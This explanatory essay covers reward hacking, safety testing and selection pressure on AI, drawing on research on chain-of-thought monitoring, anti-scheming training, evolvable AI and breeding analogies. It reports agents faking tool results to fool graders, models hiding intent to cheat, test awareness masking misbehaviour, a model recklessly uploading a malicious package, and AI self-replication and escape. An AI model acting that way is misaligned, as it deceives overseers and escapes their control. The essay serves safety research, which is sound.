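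OpenAI treats the fault as something better environments and graders can reduce. It is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model carries out a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. These graders address the worst feature of the impossible coding task, where an honest report got no reward. The history of digital evolution is also fairly encouraging, because researchers usually got what they wanted after one or more corrections.

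Those researchers could make mistakes without serious consequences, however. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They are concerned about a very capable agent that maximises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because reaching an extreme outcome takes skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good results, much as choosing from 100 attempts did better than choosing from 10,000 in the example with the exploit.

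The proof applies to an agent that maximises its objective, and RL does not necessarily produce one. Developers can also revise an objective if they notice the problem in time. The proof shows that bad proxies exist, but not that developers will choose them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result with another model, and concedes that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require assumptions about which proxies are likely to arise.

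Much therefore depends on whether developers can still see the cheating. Sims could watch his towers fall over, but a grader that assesses how an agent worked has to rely on a record of what the agent did. The agents in July believed they faced a grader of this kind, and many tried to falsify the record. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked tool results, all of them small tests, and the agents never found a general way to fool the imagined grader. They had not necessarily been trained under such a grader, and a model rewarded from the start for admitting that a task is impossible might never look for a way to cheat. But if a model can alter the record, the same grader would also reward it for successfully hiding its cheating.

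## Discarding the models that fail a test

A developer who can't fully trust the reward can still test the trained model and discard it if it misbehaves. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release to customers.

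The simplest use of a safety test is to reject a finished model that fails it. Developers can also test several candidates and continue with the best one, or train against the test by using its result as a reward or penalty to change the model. A test that works well for rejecting models can become nearly worthless once developers train against it.

### How many bad models get through

Suppose 20 of every 100 candidate models are bad, meaning they would do serious harm in use. A test rejects 80% of the bad ones and passes every good one. It therefore rejects 16 models and passes 84, of which 4 (about 4.8%) are bad.

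Now suppose that 99% of the candidates are bad. Out of 1,000, the same test lets through 198 of the 990 bad models and all 10 good ones, and about 95% of the survivors are bad. Odds make the pattern easier to see. If c is the catch rate, the share of bad models that the test rejects, then

$$\text{odds of bad after the test} = (1-c) \times \text{odds of bad before}$$

With c at 80%, odds of 1 to 4 that a model is a schemer become 1 to 20, while odds of 99 to 1 become about 20 to 1. The test removes bad models but cannot add good ones, so the result depends heavily on what training produced. This is one reason people disagree about how reassuring a passed test is. Someone who expects training to produce schemers almost every time will learn much less from one pass than someone who expects them to be rare.

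The catch rate can also fall if developers use the test repeatedly and their models adapt to it:

| Bad candidates | Catch rate | Candidates that fail | Survivors that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 80% | 79% | 95% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

In the last row, the test has hardly improved on the original 20%, but the failure rate is only 2%, the lowest in the table. A developer who watched only the failure rate would probably think the models had become safer.

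More tests help if they miss different models. Five independent tests that each caught 80% of bad models would reduce the share of bad models among those remaining from 99% to about 3%. If all five missed the same models, the last four would add nothing.

Choosing among several candidates raises a similar problem. A developer who keeps drawing fresh candidates from the first mix until one passes still has a 4.8% chance of ending up with a bad one. But successive versions of a model usually share most of their training and may have the same faults. If every version is bad and each has an independent 20% chance of passing, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The developer may then wrongly believe that the last change fixed the problem.

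### Training against the test

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen treats developers' tests as a second round of selection, which often conflicts with the first. RL may reward a model for gaming a faulty coding test, while a later check counts against it for the same behaviour. Such checks can favour intended motives. They can also favour competent schemers if the developer has no reliable way to identify them, because an honesty test that exposes a score-seeker may miss a schemer.

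Training against the test makes this worse, because the model also learns something about the test from every result. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used one language model to monitor another's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. On coding tasks, the monitor was much better at detecting cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

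The researchers then changed the reward to penalise reasoning that the monitor flagged as suspicious. Light use of the penalty helped, but under heavier optimisation the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention to cheat, so the monitor caught less of it.

A penalty for visible intent to cheat can reward concealment, even though nobody wrote a rule in favour of it, as the arithmetic of a GRPO step shows. Suppose a coding task is impossible and the model makes eight attempts. Four are honest and get 0. Three cheat and discuss it openly in their reasoning, so they get 1 for passing the tests and lose 1 for suspicious reasoning. The last one cheats without any sign of it in its reasoning and gets 1. The concealed cheat then has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven attempts have −0.38 each, so the update discourages the honest attempts as much as the open cheats.

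Developers have also trained on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) describes an error that exposed the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training.

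Redwood argues that checking 100 random samples of the reward function's inputs would probably have caught the larger error. That seems right, since 100 random episodes would all miss a fault affecting 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would find the smaller error less than 1% of the time. For rarer faults, Redwood suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in an attempt and tests whether the reward changes. It guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it admits it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

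It is unclear how much damage these accidents did. OpenAI also found that graders had seen the reasoning of several of its released models during RL. It found no clear drop in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of training, but he doesn't think Anthropic's accidents were the main cause.

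The accidents are therefore weaker evidence of harm than the experiment by Baker and colleagues, which applied the penalty deliberately and for longer. They matter more because they show that the developers did not know what had gone into training, and a safety case that relies on a test being separate from training depends on that knowledge.

### Pesticide resistance and its limits

Farmers who spray the same insecticide every year can run into a similar problem. Suppose one insect in 10,000 is resistant and passes its resistance to all its offspring, and each spraying kills 90% of ordinary insects but only 10% of resistant ones. The odds that an insect is resistant then rise ninefold with each generation. After four generations about 40% are resistant, and after five about 86%. By then the same spray kills only about 22% of the insects.

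No insect planned this or knew what the spray was. Similarly, training against a test can favour models that pass undetected, even if none intends to deceive. A model might have a habit of behaving carefully only in situations that resemble the test.

The parallel depends on heredity, however. Surviving insects pass their resistance on to offspring, but a model that passes a test may have no descendants. A developer who tests a finished model once, rejects it and starts again from scratch with an unrelated method does not breed resistance to the test. Some bad models will still pass by luck, but they won't become more common among later candidates. Resistance can build up if the developer trains the next model from a survivor's parameters, trains it to imitate the survivor's outputs or reuses the recipe that produced the survivor. Redwood raises the possibility that if developers use the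 affected models' reasoning to start off later models, the later models will partly inherit its tendency to conceal.

Farmers can slow insecticide resistance by rotating chemicals that kill in different ways, and independent tests help for the same reason. But unlike an insect facing a new chemical, a language model can use what it read in pre-training to recognise a test it has never taken.

### Models that recognise a test

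Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught models written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Across varied tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

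Some of this improvement, which would be excellent if it held outside the tests, may disappear when a model thinks nobody is checking. The models often reasoned that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. In one experimental RL run, test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Such a rise could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without any change in how the model behaves in real use. Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. The test would measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8% at 2% awareness, 7.9% at 20.6%, and 0.5% if awareness reached 95%.

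Training against safety tests is one possible cause of test awareness. In *The behavioral selection model*, Mallen warns that developers who keep seeing bad behaviour may train on something too close to their own tests, which teaches a model to behave well in tests or to recognise them. He thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can't be the only cause, because OpenAI saw reasoning about oversight increase in capability tests and games as well as safety tests. OpenAI regards such reasoning as harmless in itself, and notes that models may stop putting it into words. Fewer written remarks about tests could therefore mean either that models are less aware of being tested or that they are still aware but no longer write about it.

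A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. In an assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic had reported milder forms of the same recklessness before the models' release, but not behaviour this serious. More realistic tests would not solve this problem, though they would help with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. A model that behaves badly because it thinks it is being tested has to behave acceptably in simulations too.

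### Keeping the test separate from training

The most direct remedy is to hold out some tests so that their results never affect the reward. But developers still have to act on the results, and each change they make passes a little information about the test to the next model. A held-out test therefore stays useful longer if developers use it rarely and keep others in reserve.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed rules of this kind for RL. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and developers should track whether models recognise tests and block a run when recognition passes a set threshold.

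Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes the direct pressure in the GRPO example, because all four cheats would then get the same reward, but it doesn't remove all the pressure. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's models do not sharply separate their reasoning from their output and sometimes think in the output, so training that improves how the output looks may also change the reasoning. A threshold on test awareness is itself a test, and it would stop working if developers trained models until they no longer mentioned tests.

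Developers can also inspect the model's internal activity, which may be harder for a model to disguise than its words. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses classifiers that read this activity at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Developers can use it to stop a run without using its readings as a reward.

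*The behavioral selection model* gives a reason to expect such checks to last longer. A model can choose what to write, but it has no deliberate control over how its thoughts are represented at a low level, so it may be unable to fake a reading even if it wants to. Mallen adds that training against the classifier could still make it unreliable by accident, because the update might change the activity that the classifier reads without changing the motive. This could happen without any intent on the model's part, just as resistance evolves in insects without any intent on theirs.

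A third remedy is to find out what caused a failure before retraining. Suppose a broken set of coding tasks teaches a model ten kinds of cheating, and the developer's tests detect eight. Training away those eight would let the model pass every test while it still cheated in the other two ways. Repairing the tasks and retraining from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on them would address all ten. A method such as Trait Selection Decomposition could help find the cause, if it can reliably show which training pressure made a trait more common.

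OpenAI faced this kind of choice during the summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a long-running model, during limited internal use, failed in ways that none of its pre-deployment tests had captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests, improve the model's alignment and monitor its work over longer stretches. It then restored limited access. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but warned that a developer who patches one marginal problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb".

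His warning applies most strongly if the patches train away each symptom but leave the cause in place. Better monitoring and tighter access avoid this problem because they don't teach the model to hide anything. The new tests are also useful if OpenAI keeps some of them out of training, but they can only cover kinds of failure that someone has already noticed.

Outside assessors may be able to check some of this. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. It will have access to checkpoints, training data and records of interventions. It may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information,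 including evidence behind its conclusions. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will analyse the models' internal activity. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose the assessors well but gave them less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### Behaviour that nobody can test safely

Even a test kept separate from training could not cover everything. Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". At some point, developers may give an AI real opportunities to take control from people and rely on its motives to make it refuse. They cannot directly check beforehand whether it would refuse, because that would mean giving it a real opportunity, which is the risk they want to avoid. If the AI does take control, they cannot discard it and try again.

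Developers can stage fake opportunities instead. If a model refuses 1,000 fakes in a row, and the fakes are a fair sample of the real opportunities, the developer can be about 95% confident that the model would accept fewer than 0.3% of real ones. Across a million real opportunities, that still allows for as many as 3,000 attempts. A model that can distinguish fake opportunities from real ones may refuse every fake and accept a real one, in which case the 1,000 refusals are little evidence of how it would respond to a real opportunity.

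Carlsmith doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though his friend has never had one, and he notes that engineers landed people on the Moon without a full rehearsal. An AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. If it behaves well the first time it has a real opportunity to do harm, that is some evidence that the method works.

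His proposal begins with getting an AI to follow instructions wherever developers can safely test it. Developers then have to rule out the possibility that the AI is faking good behaviour, and study how its behaviour changes across safe tests that mimic the move to dangerous situations. He thinks researchers could learn far more about an AI's behaviour than psychologists can about a person's, because they can run enormous numbers of controlled experiments quickly and cheaply. Tools that show what happens inside the model would help answer questions that behaviour alone can't settle. He expects all this to require major scientific progress.

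The task is harder with more capable models because fewer tests are safe to run on them. A conversation with a weak model carries little risk, but Carlsmith suggests that a superintelligent AI could be dangerous to talk to at length if it were skilled enough at manipulation, and dangerous to run on most existing computer systems if it were skilled enough at hacking. A developer would need good evidence about such a model's motives before running the tests that normally provide that evidence.

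## Selective breeding and uncontrolled selection

Animal breeders face a milder version of the AI developer's problem. They choose which animals reproduce based on behavior, but they cannot observe why the animals behave as they do. Like AI developers, and unlike natural selection, breeders choose the selection criterion and control reproduction. If breeding is the better comparison, the precedent for AI is dogs rather than humans, and most dogs have turned out roughly as people wanted.

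### Belyaev's foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes in Novosibirsk to test whether selection for tameness alone would make them like dogs. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and led it after his death in 1985, described the method in *American Scientist* in 1999. Once a pup was a month old, an experimenter regularly offered it food while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months the team graded the foxes by their reactions and bred only from the tamest, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The team didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people short, so that any change would come from heredity.

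By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, so the team added a new top grade for them. That grade included 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

Breeders estimate such progress with a simple equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is heritability (roughly, the share of the differences that parents pass on), and R is the gain in the next generation. If the parents are 2 points tamer than average and h² is 0.35, their pups will be about 0.7 points tamer. A developer who continues from a chosen checkpoint keeps the whole advantage, because the copy inherits everything.

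The foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for. White patches on the head, curled tails and floppy ears appeared first, followed by shorter legs and tails. By Trut's count, about 12% of the tame foxes had a white star on the forehead, compared with 0.7% of ordinary farm foxes. Floppy ears, which most retellings mention, were only slightly more common in the tame foxes, at 0.23% compared with 0.17%.

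The white patches and other traits that appeared in Belyaev's foxes as he bred them for tameness look like trait hitchhiking. Belyaev thought the genes behind tameness also affected hormones and development. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues objected that the founding foxes already had some of these traits. They traced the Soviet farm foxes to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes for fur since the late nineteenth century, and found photographs from the 1920s of friendly foxes with white patches.

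The objection doesn't undermine the finding that the foxes became tamer, though it suggests that they were already somewhat tame when the experiment began. It also doesn't explain why white stars became so much more common than on ordinary farms. Chance might explain it, because a rare variant can spread through a small breeding group even if it has no connection to tameness. Developers who continue training from one checkpoint out of five face the same ambiguity, because the chosen checkpoint keeps all its quirks, whether or not they contributed to its selection.

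### What dogs and hens show

People have been selecting dogs for much longer. Over thousands of years, they have often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept them from breeding. This selection has made serious attacks rare, and dogs now live safely in millions of homes, but some attacks still happen. A much-quoted estimate for the United States is 4.5 million bites a year, and dogs kill several dozen Americans annually.

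That record may be good enough for an animal that can hurt one person at a time. Dogs also fail separately, while a fault in a model's parameters is present in every copy of the model.

Breeding livestock for productivity can worsen other traits. Selecting dairy cows for milk, for example, has tended to reduce their fertility. Among hens that share a cage, a breeder who picks the best layers may be picking bullies, since a hen can lay more by pecking her cage-mates away from the food. In an experiment published in 1996, William Muir of Purdue University instead housed related hens together and selected whole families by their results. Annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations.

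The breeder controls reproduction completely under either scheme, so control alone doesn't determine whether aggression spreads. Scoring AI agents as a team might similarly discourage them from harming each other for their own gain. But it could also teach them to cooperate against outsiders, as may have happened before the Hugging Face break-in.

### Competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition is taking the breeder's role away from people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there are many different systems, developers and customers keep some and drop others, and new systems copy features of old ones.

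Suppose one company's AI purchasing agent asks a manager before every order, while a rival's agent orders without asking. If the rival's agent is faster and rarely makes a mistake, the first company may have to let its agent do the same, even if both companies would rather keep a manager involved. Hendrycks expects many such decisions to hand more and more control to AI. He also expects the winning agents to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints, because such agents will help their owners beat rivals. He calls these traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it consciously intends to.

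Evolution can produce altruism, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms will protect people from AI. Animals help their relatives, and humans are not an AI's relatives. Animals also return favours, but an AI far more capable than humans may need nothing from them.

### Domestication in a competitive market

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, as does the breeding of spaniels. They think Hendrycks reaches his conclusion by moving from this broad definition of selection to a narrower one, blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what survives. Blind selection does tend to produce selfish creatures, but GPT-5 did not emerge from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. People decided what to build and release, and they can select against aggression as dog breeders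 did.

They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which processes can be more or less Darwinian. They consider AI development less Darwinian than most biological evolution, mainly because people direct the selection, but also because companies copy ideas from one another and redesign systems in large steps. They use "domesticated" to mean only that people control reproduction, so domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed highly lethal AI, just as people bred fighting dogs.

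Competition for customers is an obvious test of this reply, since a market can produce results that no company intended. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer in a competitive industry. Passengers care about safety, and airlines that neglect it can lose a lot of money. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

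Both examples depend on someone giving companies a reason to operate safely. Passengers avoid dangerous airlines because they would be on board in a crash. A company that buys a coding agent has much less reason to care whether the agent is reckless towards other people's computers, and Hugging Face was not even OpenAI's customer in the July test. Electricity users can't tell which reactor supplied them, so nuclear safety relied heavily on regulators. Boudry and Friederich count regulation and liability among the pressures on AI, but they admit that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how it works inside.

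In the purchasing example, neither company wanted a selfish agent, and neither necessarily got one, since an agent can order supplies without asking and still not seek power. But competition still ended the manager's oversight. The reply therefore weakens Hendrycks's prediction about the agents' motives more than his prediction that people will give up control.

Boudry and Friederich also consider a model that works out what the breeder is selecting for and hides its selfishness. They answer that this scenario assumes the selfishness it was meant to explain. That is a fair objection to one account of how scheming models arise, but OpenAI's experiment with penalising suspicious reasoning showed that concealment doesn't require a selfish motive.

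### Evolvable AI

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the term covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The researchers distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criterion and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it.

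Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a contained example of an ecosystem. Nobody specified what the programs should be good at, yet parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves, is harder to classify. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reports that the researchers see such techniques as moving closer to an ecosystem. He disagrees, because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce. People did set the criterion, but that doesn't guarantee the result they intended, as Sims found with his falling towers.

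The researchers' main objection to the comparison with domestication is that selecting AI for intelligence, unlike breeding cows for milk, makes the result harder to control. People control animals largely by being cleverer than they are, and selecting AI for intelligence closes the gap in intelligence between AI and people.

Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades, far beyond any human player, without becoming harder to control. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance. But a chess program gets better only at chess, whereas a coding agent that gets better at finding flaws in software also gets better at escaping from software meant to contain it. The chess example shows that selecting for ability need not create a motive to escape, but not that people could contain a system that had acquired such a motive in some other way.

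Another dispute is over whether selection by many different parties still counts as breeding. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify them. The company may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attack. The three researchers think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, and that thousands of people with different tastes produced a great variety of dogs. He accepts that some selectors will have bad intentions, but blames the resulting harm on them rather than on blind evolution. That distinction helps to identify who is responsible, but it doesn't reduce the harm.

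The debate continued in the same journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes this but points out that people bred dogs successfully for millennia without understanding genetics. *The Selfish Machine* notes, however, that breeders who lacked this understanding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

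### If AI systems go feral

A domesticated animal becomes feral when it escapes and reproduces without human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into other machines to do so. The researchers acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying also wouldn't amount to evolution if every copy were the same. But a system that could copy itself onto other people's computers could reproduce without the breeder's control.

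Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but expects that some will eventually get loose through accident or malice. He doesn't expect catastrophe, because computer viruses have been in an arms race with defenders for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but argues that those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI on the human side. His argument depends on developers solving their original problem, which is making AI both capable and reliable.

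One of Boudry's readers offered another reason for hope. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI might similarly keep its trained habits, though for how long would depend on whether they slowed its spread.

The researchers behind the warning want reproduction kept under central human control, which, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "needs to be absolute and complete". *Robot Evolution* had earlier proposed building all offspring of evolving robots in one or a few reproduction centres, which could test each robot before release and halt the whole process with a kill switch. Central control would be much harder to enforce for language models, because reproducing one takes only a copy of its file and enough computing power, not a factory. Partial control is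 also dangerous because copies that evade it would spread, as pesticide-resistant insects do.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose something more modest. They want assessors to check whether a system and its surroundings together contain the parts of an evolutionary loop:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its memory, tools or code persist from one copy to the next.
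- It has a way to produce variations.
- Something, such as a benchmark or the market, favours some variants over others.
- It has access to an outside environment, such as a web browser or cloud computers.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep records of each system's ancestry and meet fixed conditions for release, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing for themselves. These rules wouldn't stop someone determined to break them, but would help honest developers notice when they no longer clearly controlled selection.

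### When helping people pays

Hendrycks doubted that AI would gain much by returning human favours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when it would. Their model consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power, grouped into lineages that share an inherited policy. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either does something useful for people ("aligned") or devotes itself entirely to its own replication ("self-directed"). Most cycles are normal, but occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits a whole lineage at once.

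| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | New instances that a self-directed instance can finance in a normal cycle |
| c | Fraction of its resources that an aligned instance gives up, between 0 and 1 |
| B | Extra instances that a human reward pays for in a normal cycle, as a fraction of m |
| s | Probability that people reward or restore an aligned instance, between 1/2 and 1; for a self-directed one it is 1 − s |
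| r | Targeting, equal to 2s − 1: 0 if people help both kinds equally, 1 if they never make a mistake |
| p | Probability of a shock in a given cycle |
| h<sub>H</sub> | Instances that human help restores after a shock, for each instance helped |
| h<sub>A</sub> | Instances that the lineage restores by itself after a shock, for each existing instance |

In a normal cycle, an aligned instance has m(1 − c + sB) offspring on average, and a self-directed one has m(1 + (1 − s)B). Subtracting the second from the first gives

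$$m[(2s-1)B - c] = m(rB - c)$$

The aligned instance therefore does at least as well whenever

$$rB \ge c$$

It does even better after a shock, because people restore it more often. If people can restore instances at all and s is above 1/2, this condition means that selection favours a fully aligned lineage. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which a bird should help its sister if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Accurate targeting plays the role of relatedness.

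Suppose an instance uses 10% of its resources to help people. If people reward the right instances 90% of the time, r is 0.8 and the reward must be worth at least 12.5% of m. At 60% accuracy, r is 0.2 and the reward must be worth at least 50% of m. At 50% accuracy, no reward is large enough, because the self-directed instances receive just as much of it.

A safety test can reject good models and pass bad ones at different rates, but the same subtraction works if r is a good model's chance of reward minus a bad model's. A test that passes every good model and rejects 80% of bad ones gives r = 0.8. If models adapt until the test rejects only 10% of bad ones, r falls to 0.1, and the reward has to be eight times as large to have the same effect.

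Some alignment can survive even without rewards in normal times. If B is 0, the share of aligned actions that selection favours is

$$f_A^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}$$

with any result below 0 counting as 0 and any above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance, since people will help an aligned lineage recover. The second is the help that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the third is the lineage's ability to recover by itself. With a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% cost, perfect targeting and total dependence on people still give an aligned share of only 20%. The share falls to zero if targeting accuracy drops to about 85.5%, or if the lineage's own recovery capacity reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

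So dependence on people is not enough to make AI helpful, and that dependence may not last. A lineage can develop the ability to recover by itself, or grow so large that each member gets too little human help to matter. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Even if some alignment survives, it may be too little to keep the human population from shrinking.

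The model also suggests that punishment can be too harsh. People can block the replication of instances they judge to be self-directed, but some of these will learn to look aligned or to escape. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, looking helpful by 15%, and escaping by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. Instances that really help leave the most offspring only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a penalized instance's offspring. Below that range, ignoring people is the better strategy. Above it, helpful instances lose so many offspring to mistaken penalties that pretending is better. More accurate evaluation would widen the range.

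Trained helpfulness can erode once control ends, which bears on the hope about feral dogs. Suppose people then help all instances equally, shocks are rare, and helping reduces a fully aligned lineage's size relative to a self-directed one by 5% per cycle. After 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao treat as one human generation, the aligned lineage's relative size falls to about 8% of its starting value. In simulations where people kept favouring aligned instances, the change took far longer, with medians of 12 to 45 human generations.

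These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. Alignment in the model also refers only to behaviour, so a helper and a score-seeker that provided the same service would count as equally aligned.

### Learning when the rules count

People can also select inconsistently, rewarding a finished task on one occasion and good conduct on another. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study copies of an agent that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule. In 80% of generations, only the copies that finish the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that obey the rule do. A lineage whose copies always finish the task dies out in the first generation that requires obeying the rule, so it has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 generations.

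If a share f of the copies finish the task, long-run growth depends on

$$0.8\log f + 0.2\log(1-f)$$

which is highest when f is 0.8. Each copy then succeeds 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), less often than the 80% it would get by always finishing the task, but the lineage survives. This result relies on every copy facing the same conditions at once.

An agent can learn the right mixture by counting how often people reward each choice, which Brennan and colleagues call socialization. Later training that rewards only finished tasks gradually undoes this learning. Ignoring any starting assumptions, suppose an agent has seen obedience rewarded 100 times and never seen a violation rewarded. After ten rounds of task-only training, it will break the rule about 9% of the time, and after 100 rounds, half the time. If it had seen obedience rewarded 1,000 times, it would break the rule about 1% of the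 time after ten rounds and half the time after 1,000. An agent with limited memory would forget sooner.

A built-in prohibition doesn't wear away, but it also can't adapt if it turns out to be mistaken. Experiments with small neural networks showed similar patterns, although the researchers don't claim that deployed language models learn in the same way. Even so, if a developer teaches good conduct first and then runs a long stretch of RL that rewards only results, the good conduct seems likely to wear away, as tameness would in foxes if a breeder stopped selecting for it.

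### The objection to culling

Breeding means rejecting most candidates, and some people object that this could wrong the candidates themselves. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an evolutionary search for human-like intelligence could create and destroy enormous numbers of minds that matter morally. Natural evolution involved suffering on an ethically unacceptable scale, and he thought a search that imitated it closely would have trouble avoiding similar suffering.

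Nobody knows whether current models can suffer. The objection applies most clearly to a search over many whole minds, and less clearly to a GRPO step, in which all the attempts come from one model. Developers can also store the parameters of a model they reject, while a fox breeder has no equivalent way to preserve a rejected fox. But storing the parameters would not undo any suffering that had already happened during training.

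## The case for reinforcement learning and its alternatives

Developers know most of the objections to RL and keep using it, mainly because it works. Its defenders claim that RL produces abilities that imitation can't, that it can strengthen good conduct as well as cheating, and that it disturbs a model less than other kinds of training. Each claim has some experimental support, but how far it holds depends on what the model could already do and what the developer rewards.

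### Reward as a source of ability

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. One of its examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, the robot would have to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, remember where things belong, understand conversation well enough to predict future messes, and perhaps encourage children to make less mess. Perception, memory and language would not need separate rewards.

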